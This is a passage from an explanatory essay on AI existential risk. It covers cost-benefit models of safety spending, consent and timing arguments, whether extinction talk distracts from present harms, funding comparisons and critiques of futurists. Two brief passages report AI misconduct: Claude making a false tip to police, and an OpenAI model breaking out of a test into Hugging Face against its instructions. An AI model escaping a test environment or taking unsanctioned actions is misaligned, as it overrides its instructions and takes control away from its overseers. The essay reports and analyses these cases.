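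The full model's main case assumes that the risk is 1%, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. It gives no weight to future generations. In the March 2025 version, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with a range of assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. It is also zero in the main case if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. In the published chapter, Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year could be justified in most scenarios.

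The very large shares do not seem to follow from the assumptions. In the main case, spending a year's GDP costs about $85,000 per person and lowers the risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000 at $10 million per life. The model appears to compare ten years of spending with a value of life counted in single years, which makes safety appear to cost about a tenth of what it does. The 1.8% from the simpler equation makes more sense as a share of one year's consumption, or about $1,000 per person in total. For the United States, that is roughly $330 billion, close to the cost of Shulman and Thornley's programme.

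Higher spending could still be worthwhile if the risk is higher or safety work is more effective. If the risk is 5%, the AI researchers' median estimate, spending a year's GDP would buy a risk reduction worth $125,000 per person. Shulman and Thornley expect each dollar to remove a share of the risk more than ten times as large as Jones assumes in the main case, though their programme covers other dangers too. Nobody has good evidence about how much risk a dollar removes, so both results depend on a guess.

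In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari points out that it is less clear what an investment in AI safety consists of than it was for COVID-19, which caused deaths that people could count and was limited by measures with fairly clear costs. He notes that most proposals for reducing AI risk would also affect AI development. If they slow it down, any resulting delay in AI's benefits counts against them.

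### Meaning, inheritance and consent

Some reasons to prevent extinction do not depend on adding up welfare. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine living a full life but knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. The asteroid would not shorten their lives, yet many would be distressed and see less point in projects such as searching for a cure for cancer. Scheffler concludes that much of what people value now depends on others living after them.

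This gives people alive today a stake in humanity's survival, even if possible people have no claim to exist. But the stake does not keep growing with the size of the future. A cancer researcher may need several generations of successors for the work to seem worthwhile, but is unlikely to need 10^16 of them. Most people also find their lives meaningful despite knowing that humanity will eventually end.

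Ord also argues in *The Precipice* that we have a duty to the past. Earlier generations built up knowledge, institutions and art that nobody could have created alone, and extinction would end projects they entrusted to their successors. But the dead wanted conflicting things, including empires and religious uniformity that few people now want to preserve. It seems reasonable to feel some duty to pass on an inheritance, but this does not determine how much a government should spend on preventing extinction.

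A more immediate question is who may fairly take the risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who asks the passengers whether to jump an opening bridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström objects that AI companies, unlike the driver, expose 8 billion people to danger without asking them.

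Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto and stop almost any large project. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent from a well-informed public. He also warns against judging each new AI model separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. If companies accepted a real 2% risk with every release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

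Requiring consent can rule out a gamble that a welfare calculation would justify. But patients whom a faster programme might have cured have not consented to delay either, so requiring consent does not automatically favour caution.

### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what would be best for people already alive if superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. Many critics compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition.

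His simplest model assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and would have 1,400 if a successful superintelligence kept their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%, but the threshold depends heavily on the promised cures. If they added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be about 33%. Bostrom also recognises that most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, so average life expectancy is a poor guide to what they want.

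Bostrom's later models calculate how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth of its level each year, his basic formula gives a best wait of about eight months. But the formula assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, whereas the actual figure is about 0.8% of the world's population, or 62 million deaths. With 0.8%, the formula gives about 11 years. The best delay is probably somewhat shorter, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but the model greatly overstates the harm of short pauses.

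Bostrom's more detailed models often favour moving quickly until a very capable system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. During the pause, researchers could learn more from testing the actual system than from studying weaker ones. He warns that a badly designed pause might push the work into secret or military projects, or become permanent. The best deployment date also differs between people, because someone old or seriously ill has more reason to hurry than someone young and healthy. Treatments for ageing that did not require superintelligence would give everyone less reason to hurry.

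Jones (2025) found a similar effect of medical progress in an earlier model, in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. People who value extra wealth highly would accept up to a 33% risk of extinction. More cautious people would accept 2% at most, because they gain little from becoming richer. But if AI also halved death rates, even quite cautious people would accept a risk of about 25%.

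The large benefits AI could bring are a reason not to wait too long for it, but they also make safety more valuable. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner calculate that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 70% of each year's consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, if survival meant an indefinite life of abundance.

Häggström rejects Bostrom's approach in *Full speed ahead!* because it leaves out consent and people's concern for future generations. He thinks the average person would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom had already addressed part of this by stating that he considers only the interests of existing people and that his models do not by themselves support any policy.

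The harm that delaying AI would do to people alive today also weakens Shulman and Thornley's claim that longtermism would change little. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger gambles on AI than would be best for humanity. Someone who counts 10^16 future lives might wait a century to remove one percentage point of risk, although almost everyone now alive would die before the delayed cures arrived. Longtermism and concern for people alive today agree much more closely about vaccines and wastewater monitoring, which protect people now without slowing medical progress.

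## Whether attention to existential risk displaces present problems

People who call existential risk a distraction may be worried about either of two kinds of present problem. Some mean the harms of existing AI, such as biased decisions, surveillance and lost jobs. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes, told people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Others mean problems that have little to do with AI, above all poverty and disease. Both versions of the argument rely on four premises, which critics seldom spell out:

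1. Attention and money are limited.
2. Existential risk takes a significant share of them.
3. That share would otherwise go to the present problem in question.
4. It would do more good there.

Evidence can test the first three. The last also depends on moral questions, such as how much future lives count.

Attention is limited, and the neuroscientist Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that people also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public debate tends to settle on one subject at a time. Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, calls this a rare attempt to explain how concern about extinction would distract from AI's current harms. But he points out that talk of extinction might instead draw attention away from subjects unrelated to AI, or towards AI's other harms.

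### The argument about AI's present harms

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2026), in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, use newspapers and blogs to reconstruct the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does today. Critics say it does this by inflating hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helping companies steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet.

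For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They think the success of ChatGPT explains both the worry about existential risk and the growth in generative AI investment, which rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. Executives in many industries are prominent in policy debates, and those in tobacco and energy usually played down risks. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it covered only the largest models and not smaller, specialised ones.

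They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they allow for some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about present harms might want developers to focus on removing bias and abuse from training data, while someone worried about a superintelligence with the wrong goals might expect this to achieve little.

This is a fair verdict on the critics' evidence, but it doesn't show that the critics are wrong. Swoboda and colleagues rely on a few mostly American examples from 2023 and 2024. One is President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence.

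The paper rejects two other popular arguments. According to the argument from human frailty, AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as carelessness and malice, so we should work on those failings and not on scenarios of AI takeover. According to the argument from checkpoints for intervention, people will have several chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence, including by declining to build it or by switching it off.

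### What people worry about after reading the headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments that tested the claim about attention. They ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, all American except for 1,500 British people in the second. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. All participants then rated possible effects of AI.

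The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first survey and 0.25 in the third. Their rating of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points in the same surveys, although the increase in the third could easily be due to chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. Participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

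In the second survey, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The larger third survey found a slight rise instead, well within the range of chance. A single borderline result out of so many is weak evidence of distraction, but it makes "no consistent effect" a more accurate description of the finding than "no effect".

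The experiments measured opinions just after people had read five headlines, so they did not test the effect of years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every danger as serious, whereas a parliamentary committee with time for one AI bill, or a foundation with one grant left to make, has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the study is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

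Grunewald looked for signs of distraction outside the laboratory, using Google search data. Searches for most critics of present AI harms, and for the organisations they work with, held steady or increased after extinction became a major news story in spring 2023. In his statistical model, more interest in existential risk was associated with slightly less interest in copyright and slightly more in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero. He acknowledges that the model probably leaves out other influences, and discloses that he works in AI governance and is closer to the side that worries about extinction.

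He did find one case that looks like crowding out. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other national and international bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. That may be true, but the heads of government and company bosses who attend a summit have little attention to spare.

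Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on such warnings have failed to mobilise people for long, and that hearing about jobs, relationships and mental health raises concern more than hearing about extinction does.

### Where the money goes

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the funding platform Manifund, lists the main donors to AI safety. For spending on AI's present effects on society, the largest recent commitment is probably the joint one by ten American foundations, described in the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI*. Budget plans from DSIT, Britain's technology ministry, cover the government's AI Security Institute. For global health, Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing*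 (2025) quotes an estimate of aid from all donors, and GiveWell (2026) reports its own grants.

| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Philanthropy for AI safety, 13 funders | About $570 million in 2025, and about $1.85 billion expected in 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year until 2029/30 |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years |
| GiveWell's grants | $418 million in 2025 |
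| Health aid from all donors | $39.1 billion in 2025 |

The AI safety totals are sums of Manifund's entries, many of which are estimates. They include some money twice because some funders give to others on the list.

Whether existential risk takes "a significant share" depends on what it is a share of. Philanthropic funding expected for AI safety this year is less than a twentieth of last year's health aid, but about 18 times the average yearly amount promised by Humanity AI. Humanity AI is also only getting started. In May 2026, the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reported $8 million for 12 organisations and another $10 million for a later round. The comparison with Humanity AI somewhat exaggerates the gap, because regulators, courts and trade unions also spend money on AI's present harms, and some of what funders call AI safety concerns ordinary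 cybercrime or the effects of AI on young people.

It is less clear that groups working on present harms would have received this money otherwise. They mostly rely on different donors. In 2021, the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, just after the wave of publicity about extinction, it awarded the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. The largest AI safety funder, Coefficient Giving, divides its budget among causes that include global health and farm animals, so money it moved out of AI safety would be more likely to fund bed nets than audits for racial bias.

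Global health has lost money, but mostly for reasons other than concern about existential risk. Think Global Health (2025) reports that health aid fell by 21% between 2024 and 2025, largely because the United States cut its contribution by more than $9 billion. That cut is about 16 times what all the donors on Manifund's list gave to AI safety in 2025. Worry about AI is an unlikely cause of the American cuts, since the administration that made them has also resisted AI regulation. The OECD's *The latest 2026 ODA projections* (2026) forecasts that governments' direct health aid in 2026 will be 29–46% below its 2024 level, with malaria control down by 60%.

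### Whether donors gave up bed nets for AI safety

Thorstad makes the complaint about private donors. In his Into AI Safety interview, he said that movements such as effective altruism had shifted "hundreds of millions, if not billions" of dollars a year from saving lives at $5,000 each to paying high salaries in Silicon Valley and Oxford. He called the singularity hypothesis one of the most influential arguments for the shift.

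The best evidence for this comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In 2021 it tentatively planned to give $500 million to GiveWell's recommended programmes in each of the next two years. It committed $350 million in 2022, then cut its support to $100 million a year. Berger and Oehlsen (2023), in *Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations for the Next Few Years*, attributed the cut partly to the funder finding more opportunities to reduce global catastrophic risks, which is the displacement Thorstad describes. But the funder's assets had also fallen by about a third since the end of 2021, and it expected some of its newer health and development programmes to do more good per dollar than GiveWell's marginal ones.

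Existential risk accounts for some of the $250 million cut, but nobody outside the organisation can say how much. At $5,000 per life saved, the whole cut would mean 50,000 fewer lives saved a year. The real loss was probably smaller, because other donors were already paying for many of GiveWell's best programmes.

Thorstad's figure of "billions" was too high when he gave it in October 2025. Jacob Haimes, who hosts the podcast, estimated all philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2024 at about $180 million, and Manifund's figures for 2025 total well under $1 billion. Some of those donors would not have paid for bed nets anyway. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for instance, exists to support the long-term survival of sentient life.

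Funding for both causes grew much larger in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its AI safety commitments at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced a rise from the $175 million first promised for the year to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving also supplied $212 million of the $276 million for nets in Congo, its largest grant ever.

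Coefficient made the increase mainly because it expects much more money to become available. A secondary reason was that if AI makes the world far richer, health aid will be needed less in future, so it makes sense to spend the money now. In this case, taking transformative AI seriously helped move money towards malaria.

Coefficient calls the increase a one-off surge, and the wealth behind it is precarious. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* quotes an estimate that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new charitable assets. The Next Web notes that all of this money would come from the same few companies. The two causes are already financially linked, because when Coefficient invests in AI safety companies, it now gives its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that it has no financial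 interest in the AI policies it funds.

Both budgets have grown, which weakens the claim that one cause has grown by shrinking the other, but each dollar can still be spent only once. Coefficient Giving acknowledges in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions". Its health grants now have to save a year of healthy life for about $100. At that rate, the billion dollars for AI safety could have saved up to 10 million years of healthy life, if health programmes could have absorbed another billion without becoming less effective. Whether AI safety does more good than that depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the money lowers the risk. Grunewald came to think the debate about distraction was unimportant because people who agreed about the risks would have little left to argue about.

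Thorstad also complains that "AI safety" has come to mean reducing existential risk, so that money for "safety" doesn't go to problems such as military AI and the theft of data by foreign governments. Manifund's bulletin offers some support for this. It reports that Coefficient has invited proposals for new AI safety organisations, with funding that can exceed $200 million, but automatically filters out those unrelated to catastrophic risk.

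### Surveillance and concentrated power

A more political version of the argument holds that talk of extinction benefits technology companies. El Louadi (2025) draws on two critics of the industry in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. Shoshana Zuboff uses the term "surveillance capitalism" for an economy in which companies profit by collecting data about people's behaviour. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, says that three or four companies are openly amassing unprecedented power while people discuss science fiction.

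El Louadi lists three consequences: governments spend effort on controlling machines that do not exist, the leading companies escape competition and privacy law by presenting themselves as the only credible guardians of safety, and the public comes to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. If he is right, the damage would not show up in surveys like those of Hoes and Gilardi, because people could still worry about surveillance while it went unregulated.

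He calls these consequences observable but doesn't give an example of a company that escaped a competition or privacy case in this way. Much also depends on which remedy the warnings lead people to support. Expensive licensing rules could protect large companies from smaller rivals, but the ban that Sanders and Casar propose would stop the largest companies from building the product they are racing towards.

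El Louadi also argues that the threat is imaginary, because sixty years after Good's paper nobody had observed sustained self-improvement in AI. He rated recursive self-improvement as simply "unobserved", with no current impact. That was easier to maintain in November 2025 than it is now that AI writes most of Anthropic's code and does a growing share of its research. People still direct that work, so the fully autonomous loop he had in mind remains unproven. The political argument doesn't depend on this claim, because surveillance is harmful whether or not machines can improve themselves. If a few companies did achieve rapid self-improvement, their power would be even more concentrated.

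His ranking of risks also weakens the premise that money would do more good elsewhere. He rates the concentration of power as well documented but hard to reduce, and says job losses are much easier to deal with. Spending more on a harm that is hard to reduce may do little good, even if the harm is certain and severe.

The two concerns also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI already does could make other existential risks worse. A permanent dictatorship that relied on AI surveillance would be an existential catastrophe under the broad definitions of Bostrom, Ord and Greaves, so someone who accepts those definitions has a reason to resist surveillance now.

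### Rules that serve both concerns, and one that does not

The usual reply to the distraction argument is that the same rules can address both kinds of harm. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false. That assumption is too strong as a general rule, but several common proposals would address both kinds of harm. Outside auditors who examine a model before its release can check whether it discriminates against job applicants and whether it helps people make pathogens. Security rules that make AI companies harder to break into protect both customers' data and dangerous models from theft.

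Incident reporting is perhaps the clearest case of a rule that serves both concerns. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police did minor, ordinary harm by wasting their time, but it was also the kind of unintended action that people who fear a loss of control most want to know about. A duty to report such events within days would have helped both the police and the researchers. Such a rule does not remove every trade-off, though, because testing for bioweapons takes auditors' time that could go to testing for bias.

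The two concerns conflict more directly over whether developers should publish their models' weights. Grunewald notes that people who focus on present harms tend to favour openness to keep AI fair, transparent and democratic. Publication lets outsiders study a model and build on it without a large company's permission. But nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards, which alarms people who fear that AI will help someone engineer a pandemic. A law that made developers keep their most capable models closed would lower that risk, but it would also strengthen the companies whose power worries Whittaker. Legislators could allow publication up to some level of capability, but to set that level they would have to decide how much importance to give each danger.

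## How futurists, academics and companies have framed the debate

Few people can check whether AI might cause an existential catastrophe, so most rely on what others write. Futurists have mainly pointed to trends and made forecasts for specific dates, academics have offered definitions and arguments, and people at AI companies have described what they see at work.

### Forecasts with dates

Vinge's main evidence in 1993 was the steady improvement of computer hardware. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been promising similar breakthroughs for thirty years, so he committed himself to dates for the singularity, between 2005 and 2030. He wrote that if it was not coming, people would see hardware stop improving in the early 2000s, because chips would become too complex to design without more automation, and no machine would ever "wake up".

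Processor clock speeds did level off in the mid-2000s, mainly because of heat, but total computing power kept growing. Vinge was right that automation would move into increasingly high-level work. He was probably wrong that linking people closely to computers would be a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI alone, since the most capable systems of 2026 are programs that companies train. The latest date he predicted, 2030, is still four years away. He also treated science-fiction writers' trouble imagining the near future as an early symptom of the singularity, but this is weaker evidence because it may only show that the idea had caught on among writers.

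Kurzweil made many more forecasts, so his record is easier to score. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009 and 2019. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) had volunteers grade 172 predictions for 2009. Slashdot reports a later check of 105 predictions for 2019.

| Who judged | Forecasts for | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% (127 of 147) | At most 14% |
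| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| A second group of volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

The scores depend partly on how one counts the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half the marks for predicting that local roads would stay mostly the same.

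Some of Kurzweil's mistakes were about timing. He expected most learning in 2019 to involve simulated teachers. The blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) objected that nobody could download a history teacher and talk to it as one would to a person. Anyone with a chatbot can now do roughly that. If he is simply ten years early, most of his forecasts for 2019 should come true by 2029. If he expects change to come twice as fast as it does, they should come true by 2039, and the singularity he predicted in 2005 for 2045 would arrive in about 2085. But he did worse on virtual reality and computer hardware than on software such as speech recognition, so his overall score is a poor guide to his forecasts about AI.

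*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined forecasts by Kurzweil and others, including sceptics, and found that experts were generally overconfident. Company leaders make the same kind of forecast. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he said it would be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) accuses Musk of quietly moving the date. The newer forecast is also narrower, since it leaves out physical work.

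Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, turned forecasts like Kurzweil's into a warning. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in *Wired* in 2000, he wrote that a conversation with Kurzweil and an early copy of Kurzweil's book had alarmed him. Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, and because a small group could build them with knowledge alone, without the rare materials that nuclear weapons need. He proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research.

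John Seely Brown, then chief scientist at Xerox, and the writer Paul Duguid replied that Joy had projected the technology forward without accounting for how society would respond. Genetically modified food, for instance, had seemed unstoppable until public resistance slowed it. Events have partly supported Brown and Duguid, since self-copying nanomachines have not appeared in 26 years. But the campaign against mirror bacteria suggests that both sides were partly right. Biologists feared the bacteria because they could copy themselves, as Joy would have predicted, and called for a halt before anyone had made them. The social resistance that Brown and Duguid described may depend on warnings like Joy's.

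### Definitions and arguments

Bostrom uses a different method in his 2002 and 2012 papers. He defines a class of disasters, sorts them into types and multiplies probabilities by values. This lets critics say exactly where they disagree, which they can't do with a vague sense that history is speeding up. Thorstad, for example, could accept most of Bostrom's assumptions and challenge only the one about risk in later centuries. The drawback is that a calculation can look rigorous even when its inputs are guesses.

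For decades few academics wrote about the singularity. Chalmers, quoted in Awret's *Introduction* (2012), notes that scholars largely ignored Good's 1965 article. The discussion moved to internet forums, popular books and workshops run by the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. Chalmers suspected that the idea's speculative flavour had put academics off, and called their resistance "a shame". The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* then devoted two issues to his argument, with more than 20 invited commentaries from philosophers, scientists, futurists and science-fiction writers.

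Some respondents questioned his premises. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield denied that the brain is a computer that engineers could copy. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued that greater intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design ability, an effect that economists later tried to measure. The economist Robin Hanson accepted the premises but thought long-run economic trends were better evidence than Good's feedback loop.

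Journal articles on the singularity could still be speculative. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that the laws of nature make the singularity inevitable, because only an intelligence explosion could stop disorder from growing without limit as the universe contracts. But astronomers had found in 1998 that the universe's expansion is speeding up. Several other contributors wrote mainly about whether a person could survive being copied into a computer. That is a good philosophical question, but its answer would not affect how likely a singularity is.

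### Criticism of where the ideas came from

Many critics have written about the history of these ideas and the people who hold them. Such criticism can explain why an idea spread without showing that it is false. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake biting its tail, but chemists accept the structure because experiments support it. The origin of a claim matters more when people believe it mainly because they trust whoever made it.

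Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared futurists to prophets in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. He found that Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec followed a pattern from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, in which a perfect world replaces a flawed one and the saved receive new bodies. In the futurists' version, people escape death by moving their minds into computers.

The resemblance to religion is a good reason to look for wishful thinking in promises of immortality. That suspicion applies less to Good's argument, because an intelligence explosion would not itself save anyone and might kill everyone. Religions prophesy doom too, but people can test measurable predictions about AI, even if they sound religious, by checking how long AI takes to finish a task or whether software is improving faster.

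In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of their 2021 book *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods complain that they have never seen anyone in the field of existential risk discuss what "existential" means. For philosophers such as Kierkegaard, Heidegger and Simone de Beauvoir, the word concerns what it is like to be mortal, have a body, depend on others and have to find meaning without guarantees. Bostrom instead treats mortality as a problem for technology to solve. Schuster and Woods think that reducing existential risk makes sense only through confronting actual suffering, such as that caused by racism and colonialism.

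One reply is that "existential" has two meanings. An "existential threat" to a company is a threat to its survival, and using the term this way requires no knowledge of Heidegger. Schuster and Woods also concede that existential thought alone will not stop a catastrophe. Their criticism is stronger against the claim that a good future must overcome death and human biology. Someone who values mortal life as it is can reject that claim and still want to prevent a plague that would end all such lives.

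The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the most political of these critiques. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they ask why companies want to build artificial general intelligence and trace the goal to seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism (an early form of transhumanism), singularitarianism, cosmism (which hopes that technology will carry intelligence across the universe), Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that this outlook descends from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, that discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among its followers, and that talk of "safety" helps companies avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems that have defined tasks and can be properly tested.

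There is some evidence for the link to eugenics. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists "dysgenic" pressures among its risks, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children, though he expected other developments to make this irrelevant. In 2023 he apologised for a racist email he had sent in 1996. But the seven labels cover people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky, a leading Rationalist, wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, while others in the bundle are racing to build it. Globaia cautions in its guide to the paper that not everyone associated with the movements holds all the views described. The proposal to build narrower systems doesn't depend on this history, and many people who fear extinction could support it.

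In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) argues that science fiction gives engineers ready-made ideas about AI, that writers present speculation as science, and that the results suit the industry. He thinks one could often replace "superintelligence" with "magic" or "deity" without changing the meaning. He also notes that leading companies warn about dangerous AI and then suggest that only firms like themselves should be licensed to develop it.

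Grba is less reliable on the arguments he rejects. He writes that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* doesn't explain how a superintelligence would emerge, but an early chapter of the book describes several routes to one. He also sees no reason why software built for a fixed goal would come to seek domination. Instrumental convergence is meant to supply that reason, and a critic has to show where it fails, as Thorstad does.

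The New Lines Magazine article *AI hype and panic are two sides of the same coin* treats origins more carefully. It mentions that Yudkowsky wrote a 122-chapter Harry Potter story about rational thinking, but adds that this is no reason to dismiss him.

### The Coxon exchange

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon also said people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years.

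Commentators soon mixed up who had said what. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) attributed the 10% to Coxon. Fortune's headline referred to Coxon's three years "at the lab", but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had spent only four months at Anthropic. He spent most of the remaining time at OpenAI. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) quoted Hubinger as saying that Anthropic had no plan yet to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem, then restated this without the word "clearly".

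Coxon's own evidence was limited. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. This is a weaker charge than his public statement that neither company was acting responsibly.

Marcus (2026) replied two days later in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted his account of what people inside the companies believe, but denied that working there made anyone an expert on how the world works outside them. He argued that even a superintelligence that wanted power would need some way to kill everyone, and said he had never seen a convincing account of how it could.

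Marcus's challenge is fair, but it only partly addresses Coxon's claim. Marcus argued that AI will not kill everyone by 2030, while Coxon had said that its builders think it *could*. A 10% chance of extinction is alarming even though people will probably survive.

The science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, in the November issue of *Prospect*, that the industry had imposed the story of AI destroying humanity. In his account, companies drew on old tales about intelligent machines and presented their founders as geniuses whose inventions others could not understand, until they believed it themselves. He complained that journalists had hardly asked where the warnings came from. He noted, for instance, that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton had called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC's *Newsnight*. Ball left out the rest of Hinton's sentence,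 which said that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

The word "imposed" fits the dates poorly, because Good, Vinge, Joy and Bostrom had all published their warnings before any of today's leading AI companies existed. Ball himself mentions Bostrom's 2014 book. The industry took up the story and gave it a much larger audience. In an earlier article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) was more generous, writing that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere and that such claims were not purely cynical marketing.

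His best example is the language reporters used when an OpenAI model broke out of a test that summer and got into the data platform Hugging Face. They said it had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. "Gone rogue" leaves out the company's part in this. But a description that mentions only the company's carelessness would omit that the model acted against its instructions, which is what worries people about more capable systems.

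### From warnings to bills

In July, the companies' employees had already used their employers' vocabulary in *Pacing the Frontier*, an appeal to the American government. On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk publicly agreed with him.

Senator Sanders used the insiders' words as his main argument for a ban. After Coxon's posts, he stressed that the people building the technology admit it could threaten humanity's future, and he told *Newsnight* that one would have to be a "moron" to ignore such experts. Some critics of the industry were dismayed. The technology-policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal had already said in May, on the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, that Sanders, long an ally on workers' rights, had bought the story "hook, line, and sinker".

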